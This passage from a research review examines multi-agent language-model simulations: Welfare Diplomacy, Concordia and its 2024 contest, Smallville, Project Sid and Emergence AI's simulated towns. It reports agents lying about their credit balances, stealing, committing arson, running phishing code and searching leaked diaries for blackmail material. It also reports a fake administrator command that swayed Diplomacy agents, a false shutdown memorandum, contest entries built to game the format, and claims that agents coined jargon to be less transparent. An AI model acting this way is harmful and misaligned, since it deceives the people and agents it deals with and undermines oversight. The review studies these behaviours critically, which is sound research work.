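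In another experiment, every power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had one round of talks to improve its standing. Lying and sincere apology worked better on Mistral-Small than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake administrator's command to obey Turkey won over about as many powers as the best of these methods, but shifted their stated allegiance more than twice as far. Agents from different companies that negotiate over shared servers could face the same attack, which researchers could not observe in a game where agents only pick A or B.

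### What the richer game adds and what stays artificial

Welfare Diplomacy tests several skills that a matrix game leaves out. Agents have to remember who kept which promise, and they can make a pact with one neighbour while telling another something different. To punish someone, several players have to rebuild their armies, agree on a target and move together, whereas in public-goods games a player can simply pay to punish another. Moves can also serve as messages. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a player named Zijlstra recalls that Diplodocus, Meta's agent for the version of Diplomacy without talk, once entered an Austrian home centre early in a game. Players often regard this as an act of war, but Zijlstra describes it as a signal of cooperation.

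These gains come with less control. Most of Mukobi and colleagues' games used more than three million prompt tokens, which limited them to five games per condition. Duffy and colleagues partly address this by saving a position from a game and replaying a single phase 30 to 120 times, which takes about one eightieth of the tokens that complete games would. A researcher could save the position just after an exploiter's first attack and test how often each current model rearms.

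Much of the setting remains artificial no matter how many runs a researcher does. A company might hold spare server capacity in case its rivals take more than their share, much as a power in Welfare Diplomacy might keep an army instead of collecting points. But the company's rivals would not see its reserve, whereas the game's prompt lists every power's centres, units and points. The prompt also gives the complete rules, the final year and each unit's possible destinations. Players cannot redraw the map, bring in an eighth power or appeal to a court.

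The prompt also tells the agent that it is an expert AI playing Diplomacy. Players expect lies, so an agent that breaks a pact may only be playing as people do, and may keep its agreements elsewhere. Duffy and colleagues consider the game too open-ended to solve from memory, which is plausible for a whole game, but an agent can still take its idea of acceptable conduct from training data about Diplomacy. The welfare rules were new in 2023, which made recall less likely then, though models trained since may have been trained on the paper that introduced them, including its examples of gullible play.

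The variant has no human standard either. Mukobi and colleagues asked online Diplomacy players how they expected people to play it, but none of them had played it themselves. Most thought it very unlikely that all seven powers would agree on peace early and never deviate. They predicted that players would expand first and disband heavily only towards the end, with some late betrayals. GPT-4's agents began to disband in the first winter and did not rearm. If the forecast is right, the agents behaved unlike people. A deployed agent that negotiated with humans would then face partners quite different from those in these tests, though this isn't a fault in a study of AI agents.

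### Other competitive games with changed payoffs

Changing only the scores can turn a contest into a cooperation problem, but the kind of problem depends on the new scores. Mukobi and colleagues considered giving each power the square root of its number of centres at the end of a fixed number of years. If two powers have four centres each, both score 2. If one takes a centre from the other, they score 2.24 and 1.73, so the victim loses more than the attacker gains. This game would discourage war, but Mukobi and colleagues rejected it because players could keep the peace by holding their positions with their armies intact, without having to agree on how to disarm.

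*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) compares objectives more cleanly than the two versions of Diplomacy allow. Two players negotiate over how to divide a set of items that they value differently, and only the objective varies. A player earns the value of its own items minus the value of the other player's, the value of its own items alone, or the combined value. When a model plays itself, the highest possible average scores under these objectives are 0, 7.5 and 15. Training on its own successful games improved the model's results under both objectives that allow joint gains. The same design in Diplomacy would keep the prompt's advice constant and change only the scoring rule.

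*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) describes a fully cooperative form of tic-tac-toe in which both players win if they complete a pattern and both lose if they don't. The models estimated the game's expected payoff but did not play it. The game also has no social dilemma, because neither player can gain by failing to cooperate.

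## Simulations narrated by a language model

In Diplomacy, the code lists every legal order and computes its result. A narrated simulation instead lets an agent attempt anything it can put into words, and a second language model, the game master, writes what happens next. Google DeepMind's Concordia library works this way. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, took the idea from tabletop games such as Dungeons & Dragons, where one player describes the world and the others say what their characters try to do.

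### From an attempt to an event

A Concordia agent has a long-term memory, which stores sentences about everything it has observed, and a much shorter working memory. Pieces of code called components build the working memory, each handling one aspect of the agent, such as its identity, plans or finances. A typical component searches the long-term memory for relevant entries and asks the language model to summarise them. One example agent in the library has only three components, based on three questions. James March and Johan Olsen think people act as if they were answering these questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does such a person do in such a situation?

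The code then joins the components' text together and asks the model what the agent would do next, for example in the next hour. The answer is an attempt, which may fail. The game master has a memory and components too, but its components describe the world, including where everyone is and what they own. If p is the language model, and the wavy line means "is drawn at random from", the two steps are

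action ~ p( · | the agent's components)

event ~ p( · | the game master's components, the action)

As an illustration, suppose that Ana, who lives by a lake with a fishing quota, took too many fish last night and that her neighbour Tomas saw her. One step of the simulation might go like this:

1. The game master updates its components and sends Ana what she can perceive. It is six in the morning, and Tomas is mending a net beside her on the jetty.
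2. Ana's components add that she owes money for her boat and that Tomas saw her last night.
3. The model completes the text with an attempt: Ana offers Tomas 20 coins to keep quiet.
4. The game master's components show that Ana has 15 coins. After a chain of prompts, the model writes an event statement: Ana offers Tomas all 15 of her coins, and he pockets them.
5. The code moves 15 coins from Ana's account to Tomas's, and the event enters the game master's memory.
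6. The game master works out who noticed. Ana and Tomas each receive an observation. Luke, at the far end of the jetty, receives one only if the game master judges that he saw the exchange.

The next villager then takes a turn, in an order that the game master has drawn at random.

In the fourth step, the narrator wrote that Tomas took the bribe, although nobody had queried Tomas's own components about what he would do. A designer can prevent this by ending the event at the offer and leaving the reply to Tomas's components. The library's examples also run conversations as smaller simulations nested inside the main one. But the basic loop lets the narrator determine how characters respond, as in one of Vezhnevets and colleagues' sample event statements, "Bob called Alice, but she didn't respond". A researcher who used such events to estimate how often villagers accept bribes would be measuring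 the narrator's predictions instead of the villagers' behavior.

### Quantities held in code

The coins in this example are a grounded variable, a quantity that the code stores and updates so that its value doesn't depend on the story. Vezhnevets and colleagues regard maintaining such variables as the game master's most important job. If the code hadn't tracked Ana's coins, the narrator could have let her pay 20 coins she didn't have. The designer chooses the variables for each experiment. A simulated election must track votes, and a simulated fishery must track at least the fish stock, the catches and the fishers' income.

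A component can also contain ordinary equations, so GovSim's doubling fish stock could be part of a narrated village. Vezhnevets and colleagues sketch a fishing village whose main game master advances the clock an hour at a time. When somebody goes fishing, it starts a second game master with a faster clock to simulate the trip in detail and return the resulting memories.

Grounding has two limits. First, the code has to extract the size of a change from a sentence, and a sentence like "Ana pays him off handsomely" does not contain a number. If the code uses a language model for this, any misreading enters the accounts directly. Second, the designer has to decide beforehand what to ground. If Ana promises Tomas a tenth of next month's catch instead of coins, the debt exists only as text in several memories unless somebody has written a component for debts.

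### What the design gains

In a fishery like GovSim, Ana could only talk and choose how much to fish. In a village narrated by a language model, she can bribe a witness, sink a rival's boat or ask the priest to mediate, even if the researcher never thought of these options. This widens the range of possible actions, which is one way a sandbox can differ from an open setting. New scenarios also take little work to create, because a designer can write most of one in prose.

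The designer also doesn't need a payoff table. Vezhnevets and colleagues point out that game theory requires a modeller to know, or assume, how everyone's choices combine into gains and losses. Concordia agents have no built-in utility function and act by continuing a text about what a person like the one they play would do. This suits problems whose payoffs nobody knows, but without payoffs it may be impossible to tell whether an agent faced a social dilemma.

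In their 2025 redesign of the library, Vezhnevets and colleagues made the game master an entity built from the same kind of interchangeable components as the agents. A designer can leave its language model unrestricted, restrict it with hard-coded rules, or mix the two. The new version also has separate engines for simultaneous moves, moves in turn and moves at any time. A designer can therefore fix the rules of a prisoner's dilemma in code and leave only the conversation around it to the models.

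### What the narrator brings in

When the designer leaves something unspecified, a language model fills it in with what usually comes next in similar texts. Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the consequences in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, which rebuilds classic psychology experiments in Concordia. In one of them, an experimenter tells participants that they must eat a dead earthworm, leaves them alone with it for ten minutes, and then unexpectedly gives them the choice of measuring it instead. In the original study, 80% still ate the worm. In 50 simulations for each type of agent, agents whose components followed one of three psychological theories ate it in 60%, 78% and 86% of runs, depending on the theory, while agents without such components never did.

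These are the figures after tuning. In early versions, many agents objected to the ethics of the experiment, and some treated the worm as an interesting source of protein. The researchers traced part of the trouble to starting every agent in a library. They had considered the setting neutral, but combined with the agents' interest in taking part in a study, it led the model to play them as academics. The objections subsided after the researchers let each agent begin somewhere that suited its character and presented the wait as a formal part of the procedure. In another experiment, the agents were supposed to find turning pegs boring, but they treated it as meditation until the researchers wrote into their memories that it was tedious.

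Matyas and colleagues report these changes and treat them as part of the method, because the changes bring out conditions that the original theories left unstated. But since they adjusted the scenes until known results appeared, the match with those results is weak evidence that the simulation works as people do. They claim only that the mechanisms can produce the effects. A researcher studying cooperation in an invented village has no known result to compare against, so she might never discover that the village library had made the fishers act like professors.

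A narrator may also be biased toward certain endings. Language-model agents with opposed preferences tend to agree when they talk, as an earlier section described, and a game master built on a similar model might make Tomas and Ana settle their differences too. It might equally steer them toward a scandal, since models are trained on a great deal of fiction. Nobody can tell from the architecture whether there is a bias or which way it runs, so researchers have to measure it.

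The game master also has access to more information than any character. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su et al., 2024) compared simulations in which one model writes all the parts with simulations in which separate agents hold private information. Models did better in the first kind and struggled in the second, which is closer to most real dealings. Concordia keeps its agents separate, but whenever the narrator writes both Ana's offer and Tomas's reply, it acts as a single author, potentially with both characters' secrets in its context, and the resulting agreements may come too easily.

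The narrator also does not always keep the world consistent. Letting agents take their turns concurrently saves time, but Vezhnevets and colleagues warned in 2023 that it often leads to inconsistencies. For example, Ana could pay Tomas on the jetty in the same hour that he sails away. Vezhnevets and colleagues also expected that long simulations might wander from their intended topic.

When one model plays both agents and narrator, the same p appears in both formulas above, so a difference between two models cannot be attributed to either role. Suppose villagers refuse bribes in 70% of runs with model A in both roles and in 40% with model B in both roles. If A's villagers refuse in only 45% of runs under B's narrator, the narrator accounts for 25 of the 30 points and the villagers for the other 5. Without this mixed condition, a reader would probably attribute the whole gap to the villagers.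 Matyas and colleagues used versions of one model, Gemma 2, for every call, so their experiments measured the effect of the scene text but cannot separate the narrator's effect from the agents'.

*Too Human to Model* (2025), a critique of simulations with language models, describes a simulation of how something spreads through a population. If the curve rises too fast, a researcher with a rule-based model changes a parameter, but one with language-model agents may have to rewrite prompts, personas or memory. The paper concludes that such agents' behaviour is "closer to a stage play than to a simulation". Grounded variables make some of these adjustments easier, because a researcher can change the fish's growth rate without rewriting the prose. They don't help with anything that remains in the prose, such as how easily Tomas is tempted.

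### The advice that came with Concordia

Vezhnevets and colleagues, who did not claim to have solved these problems, wrote in 2023 that the field's highest priority was to identify the conditions under which a model's predictions carry over to real life. They ranked evidence that an effect occurs in real life highest, followed by controlled experiments, observational data and consistency with existing theory. They call the highest kind ecological validity, a narrower use of the term than this report's. A simulation that only suggests what to study next needs less evidence than one that guides policy.

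They prefer to test a simulation by having it predict something new, which could not have influenced the model's training or the simulation's design, and then measuring what people do in the same situation. A simulation that agrees with human data on one question may not agree on another, so they want researchers to check the agreement for each new question. It is also easier to show that one simulation is more trustworthy than another than to show that either is trustworthy.

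Vezhnevets and colleagues also recommend varying details that should not matter. In the bribery example, a researcher could randomise the names, the weather, the sum and the wording of the question for each run. If the share of accepted bribes depends on whether the scene is a jetty or a market, the result reflects the choice of scene. They add that this variation cannot replace a test on new data, and that designers should make few modelling choices and keep them general. The hand-tuned scenes of 2026 do not fit well with that last recommendation, and Matyas and colleagues acknowledge that they still need systematic checks of wording.

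Two of the problems that the 2023 paper leaves open matter most for cooperation. One is the models' familiarity with classic games, described earlier. The other is that models may reproduce stereotypes of a group instead of its members' experience. For example, a narrator might have Tomas take the money because poor villagers in stories do so.

### The Concordia contest of 2024

A contest at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, used Concordia to test AI agents rather than to simulate people. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *Concordia Contest 2024*, defines cooperative intelligence as how well an agent can pursue its own goals while also making the group better off, across varied settings and partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

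The scenarios were of five types.

| Type | Situation | What pulls against cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Pub coordination | Friends choose a pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Each has a favourite |
| Haggling | Two to four fruit merchants bargain over prices | Each wants the better price, but no deal may leave both worse off |
| Labour collective action | Workers decide each day whether to strike against a boss | Anyone who keeps working still earns wages |
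| State formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Elders must also satisfy their own villagers and keep their promises |
| Reality show | Contestants talk, then play matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma | The payoffs of each game |

Entrants submitted only the code around the model. Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, with a limit on the number of calls, so that richer teams could not win by renting a better model.

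The agent under test is called the focal agent. The organisers also wrote background agents, including naive altruists, stubborn characters and conditional cooperators. In resident mode, copies of the focal agent form the majority alongside a few background agents, which tests whether cooperation survives a minority that may not cooperate. In visitor mode, a single focal agent joins a group of mostly background agents and has to fit in with their conventions.

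A reward model, also based on a language model, then scored each agent on the outcomes that the game master had generated. The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well for itself only by finding gains for everyone, which let them treat its own return as a measure of cooperation. They rescaled each score as

(score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

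Entrants developed their agents on public scenarios. The organisers then evaluated the agents on 14 scenarios the entrants had not seen, with different times, places, numbers of players and background agents. Some of the new background groups were not cooperative.

The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. The mean score was 0.426, although scores in one scenario approached 0.9. Only five entries did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. The organisers also ranked the agents by Elo, the rating system used in chess, and the baseline came 16th of 26. It had 1,477 points and the leading entry had 1,588. Under the usual Elo formula, that 111-point gap means the leader would beat the baseline in about 65% of comparisons.

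The top five entries and the baseline then played one another. MegaMind, which had led the evaluation, came last with 1,433 points, below the baseline's 1,459, though it ranked fourth of six under three other methods. The entry taehun_cgcal, fourth in the evaluation, won the final under every method. Its designer had told it to look for common ground among the other agents while considering its own expected profit, whereas MegaMind chose from a set of "expert" personalities to counter its opponents. One small tournament can't show that this difference caused the result.

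#### Persuasion and norm enforcement

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each type of scenario with the abilities they thought it required. A requirement for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best entries differed most from the baseline in persuasion, and the lowest-scoring entries were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, for example when a colleague breaks a strike.

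The labels are coarse because they apply to whole types of scenario. Every type except haggling has the persuasion label, so the effect of persuasion is hard to separate from any other difference between haggling and the remaining four. Only the reality show has the label for following conventions.

It is also unclear whether the low scores reflect the agent being tested or the rest of the simulation. In Concordia, an agent persuades somebody when a language model writes that the listener agrees, either as the listener's decision or as part of the event. A stubborn background agent or a clumsy narrator would therefore lower the score of an agent with good arguments. Smith and colleagues attribute many failures to the underlying model, which at times produced no meaningful output, and entrants complained that their agents' actions often didn't match what they had said. The low scores therefore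 apply to a small 2024 model with various kinds of code around it, and larger 2026 models might do much better.

Some entries were designed for the contest's format as much as for cooperation. One tried to detect copies of itself so that it could cooperate with them, which helps in resident mode. Another tried to identify which mode it was in and adjusted its strategy to match. Both finished below the baseline.

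### What held-out scenarios can show

Several entrants reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than in the evaluation, which used unseen scenarios. Smith and colleagues take this as a possible sign of overfitting, meaning that the designers had tuned their agents to details that didn't recur. If the organizers had scored the contest only on the public scenarios, they would have reported the higher scores as cooperative ability.

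The 14 scenarios covered only a narrow range, however, because all were new versions of the same five types, run in the same simulator with the same kind of scoring. Hammond's rule is that researchers may generalise only to circumstances they have sampled, so the results apply only to other scenarios that the organisers might have produced in the same way. The final gives some reason for caution even there, because MegaMind, which had done best among unfamiliar background agents, lost its lead when its partners were agents that other teams had built.

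A shared server pool differs even more from the contest. In most contest scenarios, the organisers had made sure that cooperation was possible and beneficial. Companies' agents sharing a pool may face a shortage in which no allocation suits everyone, or miss a possible bargain because nobody has described the situation to them as a negotiation. They also have to change the actual behaviour of other agents or managers, whereas agents in the contest had to produce text that led to a favourable continuation. A contest score, whether good or poor, therefore does not show whether an agent would cooperate on the pool.

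Concordia would allow a harder test than this one. Entrants could develop their agents on four types of scenario and face the fifth only in the evaluation. A different model could narrate the evaluation, and code could compute the scores wherever the outcome is a quantity. If changing only the narrator changed the ranking a great deal, that would show that the original ranking partly reflected how well the agents suited Gemma's narration.

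## Towns of agents and the length of a run

The scenarios in the Concordia contest were separate, so nothing an agent did in one could help or harm it in the next. In a simulated town, the same agents live together for days, so one that cheats a neighbour on Monday may need that neighbour's help on Thursday.

### Smallville

In *Generative Agents*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2023) built Smallville, the model for most later towns of agents. It looks like the video game The Sims, with houses, a café, a college and a few shops. Its 25 agents, running on GPT-3.5, lived through two days of game time. Each began with a paragraph about its work, character and relationships, and acted without a script after that.

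An agent's history soon outgrows the prompt, so the code has to choose what the agent remembers at each step. It stores every observation as a sentence in a list, the memory stream. When the agent has to act, the code scores each sentence:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by 0.5% for every game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory. The language model rates importance from 1 (brushing one's teeth) to 10 (a break-up). Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the present situation. The code rescales all three scores to between 0 and 1 and copies the highest-scoring memories into the prompt.

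Suppose Tomas asks an agent for a loan, and the agent has these memories (the importance and relevance values are invented).

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ate breakfast just now | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Tomas repaid a small loan a week ago | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Tomas failed to repay a loan two weeks ago | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

If the prompt has room for only one memory, the agent will think of Tomas as someone who repays. A slightly higher importance rating for the unpaid loan would rank that memory first instead. Apparent trust in a simulated town can therefore depend on the retrieval formula.

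The other two parts of the architecture are reflection and planning. When enough important things have happened, which is two or three times a day, the code has the model draw general conclusions from recent memories, such as that a student is devoted to his research. It stores these conclusions as new memories, which later reflections can build on. Every morning the model writes a rough plan for the agent's day and breaks it into hours and then into minutes. The agent can change the plan when something unexpected happens.

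The researchers gave one agent, the café owner Isabella Rodriguez, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. Isabella invited friends and customers, some of whom passed the news on, and a friend helped decorate the café. By the end of the run, about half the town knew about the party. Of the twelve agents invited, five came. Three of those who didn't come told the researchers they had been busy, and the other four had shown interest but never planned to go.

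Those five agents really did coordinate, since no code moved them to the café at five o'clock. This is weak evidence about cooperation, because nobody in Smallville could gain by letting the others down. Park and colleagues also found their agents too cooperative. Isabella seldom turned down a suggestion, even one for a Shakespeare reading unrelated to her character's interests. They attributed this to instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests.

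"Generative Agents" measured believability, or whether observers find an agent's behavior plausible, by interviewing its agents about their memories, plans and opinions. A hundred human raters each watched a replay of one agent's life and then ranked five sets of answers by believability. One set came from the full architecture, three came from versions with parts removed, and a crowd worker wrote the fifth in the agent's role. The full architecture ranked first, scoring 29.9 on a rating scale developed for ranking game players, compared with 23.0 for the crowd workers and 21.2 for the version without memory, planning or reflection.

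The raters judged whether an answer suited the character, so their ratings don't measure behavioural fidelity, such as whether a town of real people would have heard of the party as fast or come in the same numbers. The crowd workers also set a modest standard, since they had no training as writers or actors.

### Project Sid

Simulating two days of Smallville took several days of computing and cost thousands of dollars. In *Project Sid* (2024), the start-up Altera increased the number of agents rather than the length of the run, putting between 10 and more than 1,000 agents into the game Minecraft. In a village of 30, agents took up different occupations, such as farming, mining and guarding. In a population of 500 spread over several towns, 20 agents began as priests of a parody religion, and the researchers tracked how far it spread. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026)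 gives Project Sid's length as four hours, which is twelve days on Minecraft's clock.

The number of simulated days therefore does not show how much can happen in a run. It is more useful to count how often each agent makes a decision and how often it experiences the consequences. A GovSim agent decides how much to catch at most twelve times. One agent in the town that Akkil and colleagues built took 1,826 actions in 15 days, but few of them were choices between its own interest and the group's.

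### How much future cooperation needs

The earlier comparison of steady cooperation with a defection that the other player punishes for good works for any prisoner's dilemma. The four payoffs have standard letters: T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and S for cooperating with a defector. If δ is the probability that another round follows, cooperation is at least as good when

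R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

This is the patience threshold. The numerator is what a player gains by cheating once, and the denominator is that gain plus what the player loses in each later round. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or one half, as before. No other strategy can sustain steady cooperation at a lower δ, because no response can push a defector's later payoffs below P.

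At a δ of 0.5 the game lasts only two rounds on average, so patience alone does not require a long simulation. Forgiveness and slow detection both raise the δ required. A player who copies the other's last move (tit for tat) can be exploited by a partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating. Deterring this requires a δ of at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is 0.67 here. If a defector collects T for k rounds before anyone responds, cooperation requires δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

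| Response to defection | Lowest δ | Average length of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent defection from the next round | 0.50 | 2 rounds |
| Tit for tat | 0.67 | 3 rounds |
| Permanent defection after the cheat has gained three times | 0.79 | 5 rounds |
| Permanent defection after the cheat has gained ten times | 0.93 | 15 rounds |

Cooperation needs a much longer expected future in a town where lies take a week to be discovered than in one with a public log of every act.

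If players know which round is last, future rounds no longer give them a reason to cooperate, by the backward reasoning already described, which game theorists call unravelling. Over ten rounds, two players who cooperate throughout earn 30 points each. But each player can gain 2 points by starting to defect one round before the other does, so both defect from the beginning and end with 10. The argument requires each player to be certain that the other reasons in the same way, and David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a small doubt about this can keep rational players cooperating until near the end.

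How long agents expect to interact is separate from how long the run lasts. A researcher can tell agents that each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, then stop after five rounds, which gives them the incentives of a long relationship in a short run. This is enough for some questions, but not for studying consequences that take time to build up, and a town has at least four of these.

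Reputation takes time to form, because others have to see an act, talk about it and meet the agent again. A debt tests the borrower only when it falls due, and by then the borrower may have forgotten it. A vote on the first day shows little about whether a rule works, because an institution has to survive somebody breaking its rules. Memory also drifts. If an agent rewrites its notes every night and a given detail has a 95% chance of surviving each rewriting, the detail has a 90% chance of surviving two nights and a 46% chance of surviving fifteen.

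### Emergence World

In the spring of 2026, Akkil and colleagues at Emergence AI, a New York start-up that sells agent software, ran five copies of one simulated town. Each copy had ten agents and ran for 15 days of real time. Four of the towns used a single model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four.

The town has more than 40 places, follows New York's clock and weather, and gives agents live news and internet access. Agents act through over 120 tools, some of which work only in certain places. For example, an agent has to go to the town hall to vote. Every agent has a timestamped record of events, a diary, and a list of its relationships with the others.

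Each agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give credits away or steal them. Any agent can propose a new rule, a new tool, or the creation or removal of an agent, and the proposal passes if 70% vote for it. The proposer's vote counts automatically, so six of the other nine have to agree. A language model acting as town hall administrator then carries out the decision.

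#### Crimes on the list of tools

Akkil and colleagues gave the agents tools for theft, assault and arson to create "genuine moral dilemmas". The system prompt describes theft as illegal and physical violence as criminal. Arson is forbidden only in its tool description, which the model reads when choosing what to do. The description presents arson as an extreme crime to use only "if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

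The prompt also lists punching and intimidation among the ways to restore an agent's "influence", one of its four needs, just before the reminder that violence is criminal. Some roles encourage similar behavior. The conflict mediator is told to "manufacture productive conflict", using methods that include physical confrontation, and the intelligence specialist is told to take what it can. An agent that punches somebody may be disregarding a rule or playing the part it was given. The text was the same in every town, so it can't by itself explain why the towns differed, but it makes the number of crimes a doubtful measure of what a model would do under ordinary instructions.

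#### What happened in the five towns

The figures below come from Akkil and colleagues, except for the crime figures, which come from Emergence AI's own account, *Emergence World*. "Confirmed lies" are false statements that the researchers could check against the town's records.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | New articles in the constitution | Confirmed lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
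| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 | 12 |
| Grok | 0, after about four days | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The GPT-5-mini agents were peaceful but died because they neglected the actions they needed to survive. The Claude agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity, and cast 332 votes on 58 proposals during the run. The prompt had asked them not to vote for everything, but 98% of their votes were in favour. Akkil and colleagues treat anything above 85% as rubber-stamping. This looks like the excessive agreement seen in Smallville, three years later and with a different model.

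The town without crimes also had the most confirmed lies. Typically, an agent said that it had no credits and would shut down unless somebody sent one, although the ledger showed that it had credits left. The 18 cases represent fewer separate incidents, because one plea sent to five agents counts as five lies. The 29 statements flagged in Claude's town, including 11 from two deception experiments that the agents organised themselves, came from about six episodes.

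The patience threshold suggests one reason why agents might lie more than they steal. The description of the theft tool warns that the victim and anyone nearby will know who did it, so retaliation can begin at once. A false claim of poverty leaves no public trace, and the liar can repeat it for days. But Claude's agents may have just obeyed a ban that named theft, since neither the prompt nor any tool description that Akkil and colleagues reproduce warns against lying about one's balance. Running the town with a public ledger would help distinguish these explanations.

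By checking the records, the researchers also corrected their measurements. They had used a language model to find deception among some 70,000 logged actions, but only 12 of the 28 statements it flagged in the mixed town proved deceptive. Some of the others were truthful complaints about real thefts. Grok's agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five to pay for harming somebody, but across all five towns only two vote trades and no bribes went through.

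#### Did Claude's agents learn to steal?

The company draws its boldest conclusion from the mixed town. It says peaceful agents "can 'learn' unsafe norms" from others, which *Emergence World* calls normative drift. The evidence is one agent, Kade, which ran on Claude and had committed no crimes in the Claude-only town. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent named Flora burned down Kade's home twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude agent had none.

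This might be a norm that Kade picked up from its neighbours, but it looks more like retaliation against one offender, which is also part of cooperative strategies such as tit for tat. The larger change was in the other direction, with violations by Grok agents falling from 4.6% of actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Even this comparison is flawed, because it compares ten agents in ten roles over four days with three agents in three roles over a longer period.

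The counts don't always agree either. The violations that Akkil and colleagues list by agent for the mixed town add up to 237, while the company's post gives 352 crimes. Flora set 28 fires according to the list and 56 according to a narrative of the same town. Different counting rules or different runs could explain the differences.

Akkil and colleagues acknowledge the main limits of their study. They ran each town several times and found the same general pattern, but the published figures come from one "representative run" per town, which can't show how often a town would end that way. They offer their observations as illustrations and don't claim to rank the models or establish causes. Every town had the same ten roles and ran for the same length of time. They used cheap versions of the models because long runs are expensive, and the companies' best models might have behaved differently.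 Counts of votes and crimes are also imperfect measures of governance and public order.

Press coverage omitted most of this. Angelo (2026) reported the study under the title *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, the kind of ranking its authors disclaim.

### Phishing, a false memorandum and leaked diaries

Emergence AI began a second experiment on 29 June 2026, with newer models and three staged attacks. The fullest press account, Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (in Hungarian), describes eight towns. Seven ran on a single model each (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5), and one ran on a mix of models. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports seven towns and a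 16-day run. Barkley's count probably leaves out the mixed town.

All the attacks came through channels the agents used every day. On the fourth day, a phishing campaign offered free credits, first through links to an outside website and then with ready-made code in the message. On the tenth day, a circular in the name of the town hall announced that human legislators were planning to shut down leading AI systems, including the town. On the thirteenth day, a search tool appeared that let agents read one another's private diaries and notes. The researchers openly described the tool as the result of a hack, so no agent could think it had a right to use it.

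#### Recognising an attack and falling for it

In Gemini's town, one agent identified the phishing within minutes and the community received a warning. Another agent ran code from the website anyway to raise its own balance. Three days later, that agent set fire to the bank, believing that a system fault would then create new money. The town's credits went to the attackers' accounts. Even the agent that had identified the phishing later used the attackers' style to get credits from its neighbours.

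The attack also had effects after the campaign ended. Three of Mistral's agents saved the malicious code in their long-term notes as valuable technical documentation. In Gemini's town, an agent found the link in an old message 46 hours after the campaign ended and tried to open it again. According to Qubit, no town removed what the attackers had left. A one-hour test would have recorded whether agents clicked the link, but not that they stored the code for later.

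The false memorandum gives the clearest example of drifting memory. No town checked the news before reacting. DeepSeek's agents checked it afterwards and established within two hours and 45 minutes that no such law existed. Over the next five days they still referred to the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries, 56 of them from the agent that had published the refutation. If the run had ended on the evening of the tenth day, a researcher would have reported that DeepSeek's town could correct a rumour.

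The memorandum also resembles a test of end-of-game reasoning, because a believable threat of closure makes another round less likely and so reduces the benefit of cooperating. Gemini's agents did not turn on one another. They passed their first constitutional amendment 78 minutes after the memorandum and five more later, voted unanimously to dissolve the bank, and agreed to move together at eight in the evening to a parallel world that did not exist. But agents gave up nothing by voting or planning an imaginary escape, so this is weak evidence about whether they would have kept sharing credits if they had known the end date. In the first experiment, too, the agents had no last round to reason back from, because the system prompt gives the time but no closing day.

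With the diaries, the towns differed more. Nine of Gemini's agents ran 185 searches in total, and one of them ran 140. One of Qwen's agents declared that integrity came first, then searched other agents' papers six times for secrets and blackmail material. GPT-5.5's agents ran eleven searches, all to find out what the tool had exposed, and one agent offered two credits for proof that anybody had based a vote on leaked material.

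#### A private language

Every town developed its own expressions, usually when one agent coined a phrase and the others took it up. In the GPT town, the phrase "clean null" occurred 863 times and meant that somebody had looked for something and confirmed it was not there. *Нова притеснителна симулация*, a Bulgarian news report, quotes the company's chief executive, Satya Nitta, as seeing clear evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent than expected. The expressions that Qubit explains do not need that interpretation. Most have a plain meaning, and agents that read one another's posts and their own summaries every day would repeat a handy phrase without wanting to hide anything. Messages that nobody outside the town could interpret would be better evidence, as would agents switching to jargon only when they thought people were watching.

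According to the same report, the Grok town ended on the fourth day, when the agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate. The town of an earlier Grok model also died out in about four days. The design of the towns could partly explain both outcomes, because agents that fail to earn credits die after a similar time whatever the reason for the failure. The time of death therefore does not show whether the agents were selfish or confused.

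### The argument over long runs

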